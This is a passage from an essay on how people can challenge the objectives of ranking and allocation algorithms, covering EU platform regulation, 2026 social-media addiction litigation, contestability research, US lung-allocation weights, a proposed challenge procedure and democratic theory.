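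The articles on ranking systems mostly impose duties on the platform. Article 27 requires it to explain the main parameters of its recommendations in its terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. Under Article 34, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess systemic risks every year, and before they introduce features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. These risks include "serious negative consequences to the person's physical and mental well-being". Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, such as adapting the recommendation system. Article 40 lets approved researchers request internal data to study the risks and the measures.

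| Step | Who can take it | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal against a removal or suspension | The user affected, or an association acting for her | One post or account |
| Complaint to the national regulator about a breach of the Act | Any user, or an association acting for users | Nothing directly, but it may prompt an investigation |
| Claim in a national court | Users and some associations | Whatever duty the court is willing to enforce |
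| Request for internal data | Researchers whom a regulator has approved | The evidence available to everyone else |
| Formal case over systemic risks, with orders and fines | The European Commission | The platform's design, including its ranking |

An association can win some changes in court without the European Commission. In October 2025, the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom persuaded an Amsterdam court to order Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to let users keep a feed without personalised ranking once they had chosen it. This changes only the feeds of people who switch. It is less clear that a national court could tell a platform how to reduce a systemic risk, because the Digital Services Act gives the Commission sole power to supervise platforms' duties to reduce such risks. A user can complain to the regulator about the ranking, but cannot force the Commission to open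 a case.

The Act also lets a platform choose its own target, such as more comments or longer visits, as long as it limits the risk of harm to wellbeing. If Facebook introduced its 2018 points today, it would probably have to assess the risks first, and the Commission could demand the data scientists' memos. But Facebook could keep the points if it found another adequate way to limit the harm.

### What the Oversight Board can decide

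Meta's Oversight Board began hearing cases in 2020. Its members are independent of the company, although Meta pays for it through a trust. A user who has exhausted Meta's appeals can ask the board to review a decision about a piece of content, and Meta must follow the ruling unless doing so would break the law. The board picks a few dozen cases a year from hundreds of thousands of requests. It can also recommend policy changes, but Meta is free to decline them.

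The board's 2021 review of Donald Trump's suspended accounts tested the limits of this remit. The board asked Facebook how the News Feed had affected the visibility of Trump's posts, and Facebook declined to answer. In a binding ruling, the board upheld the suspension but objected to its indefinite length. It also urged the company to examine whether its design choices had contributed to the tensions behind the attack on the US Capitol, but this recommendation was not binding.

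### European cases on addictive design

The Commission has used its powers over systemic risks mainly against features that keep people on a platform. In 2024 it opened a case over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users with points for watching videos. Within four months, TikTok made a binding promise to withdraw the rewards from the EU.

The later cases concern features central to the platforms' business. In February 2026, the Commission published preliminary findings that TikTok's design breached the Act. The Commission objected to the infinite scroll, which loads new videos without end and could put people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok called the findings "categorically false". It could be fined up to 6 per cent of its parent company's worldwide turnover. In July, the Commission reached similar preliminary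 conclusions about Facebook and Instagram, and told Meta to change key features or face a fine, which NL Times' *Addictive design* (2026) says could be billions of euros. MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) notes that these findings also covered personalised recommendations.

The newest step, in November 2026, deals most directly with ranking. The Commission told TikTok to change its main feed because the recommendation algorithm risked exposing children and vulnerable users to harmful content. TikTok rejected this as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). A limit on how many similar videos TikTok could show in a row would add a constraint to its system and, to that extent, change its objective. TikTok could still choose videos within that limit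 to keep people watching. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined either company over addictive design.

### The American trials of 2026

American plaintiffs have obtained faster results, mostly in money. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child. The verdict delighted campaigners (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). A judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, and Meta appealed in July. A second trial never took place because YouTube, TikTok and Snap settled with the plaintiff, a Florida teenager, who then dropped his claim against Meta (Constantin, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*, 2026). Damages make harmful design more expensive, but they do not specify what a company should optimise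 for instead.

New Mexico went further and sought fundamental changes to Meta's algorithms. The state accused the company of creating a public nuisance, a legal claim that governments also use against polluters. In March a jury imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta for misleading the public. In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and add protections for users under 18. The protections include a limit of 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram, hidden like counts, and no push notifications at night or during school hours, with some exceptions.

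New Mexico's First Judicial District Court considered evidence of what Meta optimises for, but most of the remedies did not address that objective. Its *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) cites a 2020 company presentation with arrows leading from fewer notifications to fewer sessions to less time spent. According to a 2022 presentation, 18.3 per cent of the teenagers who used Instagram in a week showed behaviour associated with problematic use. The judge found that autoplay, infinite scroll and algorithmic recommendations helped cause such use, but he left them in place and granted no relief on the "design and implementation of Meta's algorithms".

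He said that the state's requests were too vague to measure, and that granting them would interfere with Meta's business, like putting a factory into receivership to stop its pollution. He also said that they would probably violate the constitutional protection of free speech and Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from most liability for other people's posts. Finally, because Meta was the only company before the court, an order against features that the whole industry uses would put it at a disadvantage. This last reason suggests that a legislature or regulator is better placed to act. The objection about vagueness is a practical warning to anyone who challenges an algorithm's objective in court, because a judge cannot enforce a general demand for a healthier algorithm.

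One order bars Meta's recommendation system from recommending a child's account to an adult with no connection to the child, however much engagement the system predicts. In effect this adds a constraint to the system's objective, although the judge did not describe it that way. The order applies only in New Mexico, and Meta has said it will appeal.

Critics of the ruling disagree about whether it went too far. *Lessons from New Mexico* (Calvert, 2026) argues that states should not use nuisance law to make judges redesign services that carry speech. Sophia Choukas-Bradley, a psychologist, was disappointed that the ruling spared features she considers important causes of problematic use. In *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026), Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's digital lives, says the evidence against any single feature will be weaker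 because the harm comes from the combination. If she is right, banning features one at a time may achieve little while the company can still build new ones for the same purpose.

Three weeks later, Meta settled with 47 states, ending a trial in Oakland before Zuckerberg testified. It agreed to pay up to $17.2 billion over ten years, according to PPC Land (2026), and has six months from late August to change its products. Fortune (2026) puts the cost at roughly 1 per cent of the company's expected revenue over the decade. By default, users under 18 will be limited to two hours a day, with no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift these limits. Young users can also choose a feed without personalised ranking. WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* reports that an independent auditor will have wide access to information and may speak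 to the states' attorneys general.

One critic, Rubinowitz, told Techopedia that "the states put a meter on the machine" and that the personalised feed survived untouched. Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, said the agreement gave parents more control and should become a standard for the industry. Both descriptions can be true, because a cap reduces what Meta gains from holding a teenager's attention for a third hour, but Meta can still rank the feed to hold it for the first two. So far, no American verdict, order or settlement from 2026 has required a platform to replace engagement with another target.

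### Stray's proposal and what followed

*Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (2020), an early paper by the researcher Jonathan Stray, proposes a way for a company to choose a different target. The company would identify the community that its system affects and work with members of that community to choose a measure of their wellbeing. Managers could use this measure to judge their teams, engineers could build it into the algorithm, or both. The company would then check the results and adapt. Stray left open how a community should take part and how the process would affect profits.

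His examples included Facebook's 2018 change, which then looked like a large platform adopting a wellbeing goal. Documents that became public a year later showed that Facebook had not followed much of his process. It had chosen the points without involving its users, and when its researchers found bad effects, it made fixes conditional on the same points.

Researchers later found ways to test other targets without a platform's cooperation. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Piccardi and colleagues recruited 1,256 X users to install a browser extension that reordered their feeds. For ten days during the 2024 US election campaign, the extension showed some of them fewer posts expressing hostility towards political opponents or contempt for democracy. These users' feelings towards the other party warmed by about two points on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect was small, and the study measured political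 feeling rather than wellbeing. But it gave outsiders the kind of evidence that only Facebook's own staff had in 2018. X could not veto the experiment, though it also could not be made to act on the results.

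## How can a system be designed so that its objective is open to dispute?

The researchers who reordered X users' feeds had to write a browser extension because X gave outsiders no way to try a different objective. Designers can provide a way through contestability by design, which means building ways to dispute a system into it from development onward. People can then question what the system will optimise before it has refused anyone.

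### From appeals to design

The legal scholar Marco Almada proposed contestability by design in 2019 as a way to protect the rights in the GDPR. As Lyons and colleagues summarise his argument, a right to appeal is not enough, and developers should also involve a representative sample of the people affected while designing the system. These people might notice risks that the developers missed, which should leave fewer decisions to contest later.

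Most of the submissions that Lyons and colleagues analysed from Australia's 2019 consultation treated contesting as something a person does after a decision, through existing complaints procedures, ombudsmen and courts. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, was one of the few to suggest building due process into the system itself. Universities and companies wrote most of the submissions, so they are weak evidence of what people on benefits would have wanted.

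An Australian case from the same period shows how little appeals can achieve alone. For four years, the government used an automated system, now known as robodebt, to compare welfare records with tax returns and demand repayment of supposed debts. People could appeal to a tribunal, which cancelled some debts for reasons that applied to the whole system, but the government kept using it. Ministers conceded that the system was unlawful and agreed to refunds only after a class action.

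Alfrink and colleagues turned Almada's idea and similar proposals into a framework of five system features and six development practices. Some parts of the framework let people dispute a system's objective and others let them dispute its individual decisions, though the framework itself does not make this distinction.

| Part of the framework | Example | What it mainly reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Feature: built-in safeguards | A second system checks each result | The decision, unless the safeguard adds a new constraint |
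| Feature: interactive control | An official overrides the score | The decision |
| Feature: explanations | A letter gives the reasons for a refusal | The decision, unless the letter also defends the rule |
| Feature: human review | A person reconsiders the case | The decision, unless groups can complain together |
| Feature: tools for scrutiny | Documents trace the stated aim through to the code | The objective |
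| Practice: safeguards before development | An impact assessment | The objective, if the assessors may question it |
| Practice: "agonistic" development, which treats conflict as legitimate | Affected people argue over what to measure | The objective |
| Practice: quality checks during development | Testing for bias | Errors, and sometimes the proxy |
| Practice: quality checks after launch | Monitoring results and appeals | Errors, and sometimes the proxy |
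| Practice: risk mitigation | Training the staff who use the system | The decision |
| Practice: third-party oversight | An outside body audits the system | The objective, if its remit allows |

A software team could add most of the features for contesting single decisions to a finished system. Opening the objective to dispute takes more, because officials have to reveal their choices and let others argue about them. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021) notes that developers may also find it hard to revise their first assumptions once somebody contests them.

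Some computer scientists want the software itself to respond to challenges. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024) argues that technical research has mostly neglected contestability, and recommends methods that represent reasoning as arguments which support or attack one another. Such a system might list "her daughter lives with her" among its reasons for refusing Marta, and drop that reason when she proves it false. It could also list "every point of satisfaction counts equally", which she could challenge too, but people would have to decide whether she was right.

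### What have researchers tested?

Alfrink and colleagues acknowledge that their framework draws mostly on theoretical work and that nobody had validated it. Later studies have mainly asked people to react to imagined systems.

For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (2025), Yurrita, Verma and colleagues interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to visitors. Each read a fictional letter from their city accusing them of renting illegally and warning of a fine of up to €21,750. They then read about the AI system behind the accusation. Amsterdam had designed it to help officials decide which reports of illegal rentals to investigate, but had not put it into use by January 2024.

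Everyone first wanted to know why the city suspected them. A few also questioned the system itself, but only when they imagined that they had not rented out their home at all and would struggle to prove it. People who knew little about AI mostly saw no use for details of how the model worked, while those with experience of AI fairness wanted to examine how the city had developed it.

The interviewees thought it would be more realistic to challenge the system together. One said they might join a consortium if friends had received the same letter, but would not challenge the system alone. Many wanted help from an independent person with legal and technical knowledge. The interviewees also thought it unfair to have to correct the city's mistakes, and some asked for compensation for their time.

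These answers suggest that publishing an objective would not by itself lead many people to challenge it. A few interviewees said they read the information about the system only because the interview required it, yet some raised concerns only after reading it. All 21 had at least a bachelor's degree, so residents with less education might need more help. The scenario also gave them little reason to dispute the aim of preventing illegal rentals, because they were defending themselves against an accusation.

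Researchers in two other studies consulted people who build and run public systems. For the Amsterdam camera-car study, Alfrink and colleagues made a video about an imagined camera car that residents could contest, and discussed it with 17 civil servants who worked with AI. The researchers concluded that the residents who take part may not represent the others, that new ways of contesting AI should fit into the city's existing democratic practices, and that cities need more capacity to develop and run AI responsibly.

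In *Envisioning Contestability Loops* (2024), Alfrink, Keller and colleagues held five workshops in which 18 practitioners redesigned existing public systems to make them easier to contest. The workshops produced ten designs on paper. Together, the three studies involved 56 people and no working system. They are useful evidence of what people say they need, but they can't show whether anyone would use these designs or whether an institution would change its objective in response.

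### What do published weights give a challenger?

The American system for allocating lungs is an example from practice. Since 2023, each patient has received a score out of 100 for every lung on offer, and the public can see how many points each consideration is worth. In May 2026, the national transplant network changed those weights. *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, published by HRSA, the federal health agency that oversees the network, lists the weights before and after the change.

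The table applies both sets of weights to two invented patients. Rosa has antibodies that rule out many donors, and her hospital is far from this one. Tom is easier to match and much closer. The example assumes that each keeps the same share of the efficiency points, although the network also changed how it converts distance into points.

| Part of the score | Maximum, old and new | Rosa, old and new | Tom, old and new |
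|---|---|---|---|
| Expected survival on the waiting list, over one year | 25 and 23.6 | 15 and 14.2 | 13 and 12.3 |
| Expected survival after a transplant, over five years | 25 and 23.6 | 18 and 17.0 | 18 and 17.0 |
| Biology that makes matching difficult | 15 and 14.2 | 9 and 8.5 | 3 and 2.8 |
| Priority for children and past living donors | 25 and 23.6 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Efficient placement | 10 and 15 | 3 and 4.5 | 9 and 13.5 |
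| **Total** | **100 and 100** | **45 and 44.2** | **43 and 45.6** |

The change puts Tom ahead of Rosa, although neither patient's health has changed. It also raises the value of the most efficient placement from 40 to 64 per cent of the highest possible urgency score. A patient can object to the new figure without knowing how the survival models work. She can also see that the score counts survival over the five years after a transplant, the same period that caused the dispute over British livers.

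HRSA's reason for the change was that hospitals and organ agencies were more often offering lungs outside the official order. In a preliminary analysis, it linked the increase to the system introduced in 2023. Shorter travel distances should make organs easier to place and may reduce the temptation to skip patients. HRSA accepts that the new weights will not solve the whole problem.

The network's own lung committee unanimously opposed the change. In February 2026, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), supported by 17 other patient organisations, asked HRSA to explain the change. The foundation cited the committee's modelling, which predicted more deaths on the waiting list, especially among patients who are hard to match. It also argued that the problem of skipped patients had largely resolved itself. The lung transplant programme at Penn also told HRSA that the evidence for the change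 was insufficient.

Published weights let people check the challengers' claims as well. The Lung Transplant Foundation says in *An Urgent Advocacy Update on Lung Allocation Changes* that the points for efficiency came from biological factors such as blood type and height. But the network cut every other part of the score in proportion, and the biological factors supplied less than one of the five points. The foundation may still be right about the harm. Patients like Rosa can accept so few donors that they often need one from far away, so they lose more than others when distance counts for more.

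Publication did not give patients a say before the weights changed. The network's board approved the new weights in November 2025 as an emergency action, and HRSA (2026) confirmed in May that they were in effect while public comments remained open until 3 July. The board does not appear to have announced a final decision by early December.

The dispute has also affected other organs. OPTN's *Update on Continuous Distribution of Livers and Intestines* invited the public to help set the weights for a future liver score by comparing the factors that might go into it. If people judged urgency twice as important as biology and three times as important as distance, the three would receive about 55, 27 and 18 per cent of the points. OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata Update* describes similar work, including public input and a request for modelling. But according to HRSA's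 *A Year in Review* (2026), the agency told OPTN to pause such projects until it had dealt with the skipped patients.

### A procedure for challenging an objective

Marta's city could do better by adopting a procedure for challenging an algorithm's objective. No public body appears to have tried all six steps below together. Some have a precedent or come from the research, while others are inferences from failures elsewhere.

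#### 1. Publish the objective and the rejected alternatives

The city would publish its aim, its proxy, the twelve-month horizon, the weights and the limit of 100 places, along with the alternatives it had rejected and why. The lung score is a precedent for publishing weights, and the Haringey ruling on consultation supports publishing the rejected alternatives.

One objection is that people will exploit weights they can see. Rosa cannot change her blood type, though a patient who can travel may be able to register at more than one hospital. Marta's city has a bigger problem, because if it announced that scores below 5 earned triple weight, some applicants who would otherwise report a 6 would report a 4.

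Secrecy would not remove that incentive, since applicants can guess that appearing worse off helps their case. The city could rely partly on something harder to fake, such as a nurse's assessment. If publishing the details would do real damage, as it might in fraud detection, the institution could show them to an independent body that can challenge them on the public's behalf.

#### 2. Let outsiders rerun past cases

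People also need to see what different weights would do. Harrison's calculator let liver patients test one case at a time, but people challenging the objective need to see results for all patients. RT Magazine reports that researchers used registry data on 3,917 lung transplant candidates at 61 centres to model the new American weights. They found fewer suitable donors within reach in the western United States than in parts of the Midwest and South, so a heavier penalty for distance could hurt western patients.

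In the smaller version of Marta's scheme, with four applicants and two places, rerunning the original files with different weights for people below 5 gives these results:

| Weight on gains for people below 5 | Who gets the two places | Total expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.2 | Henrik and Ingrid | 1.7 points |
| Between 1.2 and 2.75 | Henrik and Jonas | 1.6 points |
| More than 2.75 | Jonas and Marta | 0.9 points |

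The rerun shows that a weight of 2 would give a place to Jonas, the worst-off applicant, and reduce the total gain by only 0.1 points. The council might have assumed that helping the least satisfied would require a much larger reduction. But Marta would learn that she needs a weight above 2.75, which the council could reasonably reject while accepting half of her argument.

This calculation takes little work because the city already has a prediction for each applicant and only has to combine the predictions differently. Changing the proxy is harder. If the city never asked whether applicants could leave the house, it can't rank last year's applicants by that measure. A social media company also can't know how people would have reacted to posts it never showed them. For such systems, outsiders would need small live trials, which cost more and take longer.

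Designers can keep the cost down by predicting each outcome separately and applying the weights at the end. From the start, they can also collect a few measures besides the official proxy. To protect applicants' privacy, the city could test the weights people request and publish only the totals.

#### 3. Decide who may file

Marta should be able to file a challenge, but the procedure should not depend on her doing so. In the Australian consultation, several organisations wanted to allow class actions and let other bodies act for the people affected. Victoria's information commissioner suggested including people a system might affect in future. On that basis, the city could accept challenges from applicants, carers, charities and an ombudsman.

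This would answer part of the complaint that contestability burdens the people who have just been harmed. A charity can pay a statistician, and it will still exist if Marta becomes too ill to continue. But organised groups will always find the procedure easier to use than isolated people. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that public bodies could fund citizens' groups while leaving them independent. The city should also invite replies from people like Ingrid, who would lose under the proposed weights, because a charity for the least satisfied residents has no reason to speak for her.

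#### 4. Give a reasoned answer by a deadline

A consultation can collect hundreds of objections without changing anything. LifeLink of Florida, which recovers organs from donors, accepted that the transplant network's board had the right to overrule its lung committee, but asked the board to acknowledge the committee's advice and explain why it had departed from it. Wales already requires something similar when a public body declines to follow a recommendation from its Future Generations Commissioner.

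Marta's city could promise to answer complaints within six months and before the next round of applications. It would include a rerun with the proposed weights, if possible, and say whether it disputed the facts or disagreed about what mattered. Statisticians could answer a complaint that the survey misses changes in people's lives, but the elected council would have to answer one about the weights. The council could still refuse to change them, but residents would know its reasons and could hold councillors to account for them at an election.

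#### 5. Let similar appeals trigger a review

Robodebt shows why someone has to connect individual appeals. The tribunal's rulings revealed a fault in the system, but no ruling required the government to examine everyone else's debt. Alfrink and colleagues recommend monitoring disputes for signs of such faults, and some of Yurrita and colleagues' interviewees wanted to compare cases for the same reason.

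The city could automatically open a review whenever 30 appellants made the same complaint in one year, whether or not their appeals succeeded. The forty people who wrote that better-off applicants had received places would then get an answer to their real objection. The threshold of 30 is arbitrary, and a city would have to adjust it with experience.

A campaign could easily reach any such threshold. The Lung Transplant Foundation offered supporters a template that took a minute to complete, and nearly 350 people used its platform to comment before the deadline. Their comments are good evidence that people care but add few new arguments. The number of complaints should therefore decide only whether the city holds a review, and the outcome of the review should depend on the reasons and evidence.

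#### 6. Decide what happens to past decisions

If the city changes its objective, it must decide what to do about the people it ranked under the old one. When the American lung weights changed, the network recalculated the score of everyone still waiting. It kept the exceptions it had already granted but reduced their points in proportion. Financial losses are easier to reverse, as Australia's refunds show.

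Marta's city could let current recipients finish their year of support and offer the next vacancies to people who would have qualified under the new rule. What it owes past applicants might also depend on why the rule changed. If the survey failed to measure wellbeing, the city wronged some applicants by its own standard and owes them more than a chance to reapply. If a new council cares more about the least satisfied, the old refusals were correct when officials made them, and applying the new rule from the next round would be fairer to people who relied on the old one. No source settles how much compensation either group should get.

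All six steps take staff time, and Yurrita and colleagues point out that people may want more from contestability than public bodies have the resources to provide. A city with 100 places could limit itself to one full review a year and dismiss repeated challenges that contain no new evidence or argument. Those limits would be harder to justify for a system that affects millions of people.

### Who could invoke such a procedure?

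A written procedure does not necessarily give anyone a right to use it. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, a study of 49 documents on AI from 19 American state governments, including 31 from North Carolina. They recorded whether each rule bound anybody and whether an affected person could invoke it. An AI model helped code the documents, but researchers checked its work and judged the rules' legal force themselves. They also interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council, five before the state published its AI plan in July 2026 and four afterwards.

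North Carolina requires its agencies to keep lists of the AI systems they use and to notify people those systems may affect. But the document that requires the notice also says it creates no enforceable right, so a benefits applicant who isn't notified cannot enforce the requirement. Gaikwad and colleagues found no rule in effect that gave people a specific right to challenge or correct the state's AI-assisted decisions. Applicants for public assistance can use the ordinary appeals process, but those who don't know that AI played a part have little reason to question its role.

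Under the narrow test that Gaikwad and colleagues use, a decision is contestable if a person can learn that AI influenced it, challenge it and see it corrected. A right to dispute the objective would go further. The state's plan recommends giving the public a way to comment on the state's AI systems by December 2026 and staff who can hear their concerns by December 2027. Each recommendation has an owner and a date, but those for the state's own systems do not specify a law or a budget that would turn them into rights.

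The interviews help explain why. A governor can order agencies to list their systems, but a right that people can enforce in court needs legislation. Members also worried about staffing, and one said that "the strategic roadmap has recommendations, the budget has mandates". The study covers one state in detail and includes no interviews with people affected by its systems, so it is stronger evidence of what the rules allow than of how agencies treat people in practice.

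If Marta's city adopted all six steps only as internal guidance, she could read the weights, do the calculations and file a challenge, but she would still have no right to demand a reply if the deadline passed without one. To give her that right, the council or the legislature would have to write the duty to answer into law and say who can enforce it.

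## Should a lawfully chosen objective stay open to challenge?

Before giving residents a legal right to challenge its objective, the council might ask why they should have one. Suppose candidates debated home support during the last election, and the winners then lawfully voted for life satisfaction and equal weights. Marta had a vote, and her side lost. If she can make the council reconsider, she gets a second chance at a question her fellow citizens have already settled. Philosophers have argued about such second chances mostly in relation to laws and courts. Much depends on what the challenger can force the council to do.

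### Why winning an election may not be enough

The philosopher Philip Pettit belongs to the republican tradition, which holds that people are free only if nobody has arbitrary power over them. Pettit (2002), in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, distinguishes two mistakes a government can make. It can overlook a policy that good public reasons support, or adopt one that they don't. Elections help prevent oversights, because candidates compete to find ideas that voters will like. They are worse at stopping bad policies, because a majority may vote for its own interests and well-connected insiders may get theirs adopted unnoticed. Pettit therefore gives people two roles. They jointly author policy by voting, and they edit it, individually or in groups, by challenging decisions before an impartial body with some prospect of success.

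A council that may have to defend its weights will probably choose them more carefully, even if nobody complains, just as writers take more care when they know an editor will read their articles.

In *The what, the why and the how of democracy*, Pettit (2025) points out that the word "democracy" took on its purely electoral sense only in the mid-nineteenth century. The Greek original referred to a system in which citizens had a good deal of equal power, so Pettit's account need not be seen as adding something to democracy from outside.

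Pettit uses "public reasons" to mean considerations that everyone in a society accepts as relevant, even if they disagree about how much each one matters. His examples in *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004) include general prosperity and the complaint that a policy would make life difficult for the poor. A wish to gain an advantage over other people doesn't count. Marta could challenge the twelve-month horizon on this basis if the council had chosen it to please a contractor whose programme worked quickly.

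The theory supports Marta's challenge less if the council chose equal weights honestly. Pettit accepts that people may agree on the relevant reasons and still weigh them differently. They may then have shared reasons to settle the matter by a majority vote, an impartial umpire or even a lottery. Marta has a strong claim to check that the weights don't serve a faction, but a much weaker claim to have them changed because she would have chosen different ones.

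Votes can also go wrong when nobody acts selfishly. Pettit shows that a group can contradict itself even though each of its members is consistent. In Marta's city, it could happen like this:

| | The worst-off should come first | If they should, low scores need extra weight | Low scores should get extra weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor A | Yes | No | No |
| Councillor B | No | Yes | No |
| Councillor C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
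| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Councillor A wants to put the worst-off first but doubts that the survey identifies them. Councillor B trusts the survey but wants the largest total gain. Each can consistently vote against giving extra weight to low scores. But together the councillors have decided to put the worst-off first, agreed that this requires the extra weight, and refused to give it. Marta could point this out without questioning anyone's right to vote. Pettit uses the problem to argue against government by referendum, because a whole population cannot notice and repair such a contradiction as a legislature can. Even a legislature may need somebody to point out the contradiction.

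### Reasons that the losing side could accept

*Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2017) treats an organisation as accountable for an algorithmic system if it must justify the system to the people affected and may face a sanction if the justification is inadequate. If the organisation itself decides what is adequate, accountability becomes a formality, but if each affected person decides, someone with unusual beliefs could reject even the most careful system. Binns proposes that the organisation must justify its system by standards that all reasonable people could accept, whatever their religion or philosophy, even if some of them dislike the result.

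The justification has to cover what the system is for. People may care more about whether a search engine favours popular, authentic or new pages than about how the software finds them. Marta's city therefore couldn't answer her just by showing that its predictions were accurate.

The city might reply that it follows rules an elected legislature has already made. Binns answers that lawmakers cannot foresee how every system will develop, and that breaches may come to light only when an organisation has to state its goals and the limits on pursuing them. That answer is a good reason to make the city explain itself, but it treats the explanation mainly as a way to enforce existing law, so it gives Marta little help if the city has broken no law.

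The same standard restricts what challengers can demand. If landlords used to favour tenants of one religion and a new scoring system stops doing so, those tenants cannot object to losing their advantage. But the standard is more useful for ruling out objectives than for choosing among those that remain. Reasonable people could accept either equal weights or extra weight for low scores. Binns leaves the exact content of the shared principles open, so Marta could be entitled to an explanation and still lose the argument.

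### When people will never agree

Pettit and Binns both rely on reasons that people share, but the political theorist Chantal Mouffe doubts that such reasons can settle the deepest conflicts. In her "agonistic" account of democracy, some disputes over values have no solution that everyone could rationally accept, and any apparent consensus leaves somebody out. She wants institutions to let people carry on these disputes as adversaries who respect one another's right to disagree. Alfrink and colleagues drew on this tradition when they recommended making room for conflict while a system is being developed.

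On this view, Marta's continuing disagreement is reason enough to keep a way of raising the matter again, even if she can't prove that the council violated a shared standard. This protects people whose complaints sound unreasonable to officials. A resident who says that nobody should rank old people by how much happier they could become may understand the formula and reject the idea of comparing them at all.

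But the city still has to answer 600 applications, and expecting endless conflict doesn't help it decide them. It also doesn't justify letting one challenger block the policy, because if no objective can satisfy everyone, Marta's preferred one can't either. White (2014) suggests that republican theories such as Pettit's may help balance the agonistic view with the deliberative one, in which citizens try to reason their way to a decision. For example, the city could hold a vote to set its objective for a fixed period and guarantee opponents a chance to reopen it afterwards.

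### The case for letting a vote settle it

In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2006) objects to letting judges override laws passed by an elected legislature. He assumes a society in which elections and courts work reasonably well, most people take rights seriously, and they disagree in good faith about what those rights are. He thinks equal votes should settle such disagreements.

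Waldron imagines a citizen who dislikes a decision and asks why these particular people made it and why they did so by counting votes. A legislature can answer both questions. The citizen had an equal say in choosing its members, and majority voting gives each opinion the greatest weight it can have while all opinions count equally. The US Supreme Court has no comparable answer. Its nine judges don't represent anybody, yet they too decide by majority, sometimes by five votes to four. Waldron thinks the case that courts protect rights better is inconclusive at best, so he sees nothing to outweigh the unfairness. In his view, people turn to judges when they want "greater weight for their opinions than electoral politics would give them".

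Defenders of judicial review reply that majorities can oppress minorities. Waldron answers that losing a vote isn't oppression. He worries much more when the people who lose the vote are also the people whose rights are at stake, as when white legislators vote to preserve white privilege and black legislators vote against it. It's hard to say whether Marta's case is like this. Residents with low scores who need home support are a small group, and a contented majority could easily neglect them. But many of those voters have elderly parents or expect to need help themselves one day, so they may not vote against people like Marta.

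Waldron says in a footnote that people in an overcrowded lifeboat should not vote on which of them goes overboard, but they may vote on whether to draw straws or make the oldest leave. The same distinction applies to decisions and objectives, so the council should not vote on whether Marta gets a place, but it may vote on the ranking rule. If councillors could see which residents each set of an algorithm's weights would help, though, voting on the weights could be almost the same as voting on the residents. They would do better to compare total effects without seeing any names.

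Waldron's argument also doesn't protect every lawfully chosen objective. He defends laws passed by a legislature, and he accepts that courts may make officials obey the law. A vote by an elected council has some of the same authority, but a weight chosen by an official or a contractor doesn't. No electorate chose the liver score's five-year limit or Facebook's points, so a patient or user who objects to them hasn't lost a fair vote.

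Other scholars dispute the argument even where there has been a vote. *Democracy and Disagreement* (Eisgruber 2002) rejects the idea that disagreement by itself obliges a government to be neutral and therefore to use majority voting. *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review* (Fallon 2008) argues that courts and legislatures should both be able to block laws that may violate fundamental rights, even if courts are no better at defining those rights. Requiring two approvals makes sense when letting a bad law through is worse than stopping a good one. This may be true of a law that discriminates, but it is less plausible for the weights in Marta's city, where every ranking turns 500 people away. If a judge blocked equal weights to protect Marta, someone like Henrik could lose his place.

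### Would constant challenges do more harm than good?

If the weights could change at any time, applicants' families would struggle to plan for care. Waldron points out that any society needs a procedure whose decision is final. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, adds that people can learn how an AI system governs them only if its rules and categories stay fairly stable. Abiri proposes, among other things, fixed dates for amending the rules and a right to petition for changes and receive a response. The city could then hear objections throughout the year but change the weights only between rounds of applications.

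A harder problem to solve is that organised groups will make the most use of any right to challenge. Pettit points out that when a policy helps many people a little and harms a few people a lot, the few usually have more reason to organise and find it easier. Suppose new weights would slightly improve the chances of hundreds of scattered applicants but take a dozen places from one housing complex. The council would probably hear mostly from people in that complex.

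Pettit suggests a deliberative opinion poll for such cases, in which a random sample of perhaps 300 people meets, learns about the issue and discusses it before giving opinions. The council could use one to find out whether other residents share a campaign's view. Refusing to hear challenges would not solve the problem, because organised groups also lobby councillors and help to pay for election campaigns. Isolated people can sometimes organise too, if they have the means. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) gives the example of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs that kept workers from sharing information about the jobs. An independent tool called Turkopticon let workers warn one another about bad employers and act together to get better work.

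Another objection is that critics hold algorithms to an unusually high standard. As Huang and Grote report, Taylor (2024) and Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that a right to an explanation would require far more openness than people expect from service industries, public policy or even the best science, and conclude that the right must be made much more limited or abandoned. Marta's city doesn't publish how many points of life satisfaction it thinks a library is worth, and a social worker choosing among applicants would struggle to say how much weight she gives each factor.

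This objection is strong against demanding a full account of how a complex model reached every result, but weaker against publishing an objective, which the city has already written down to program the algorithm. Governments publish pension ages and benefit rates, so treating algorithms like other rules would mean publishing the weights as well.

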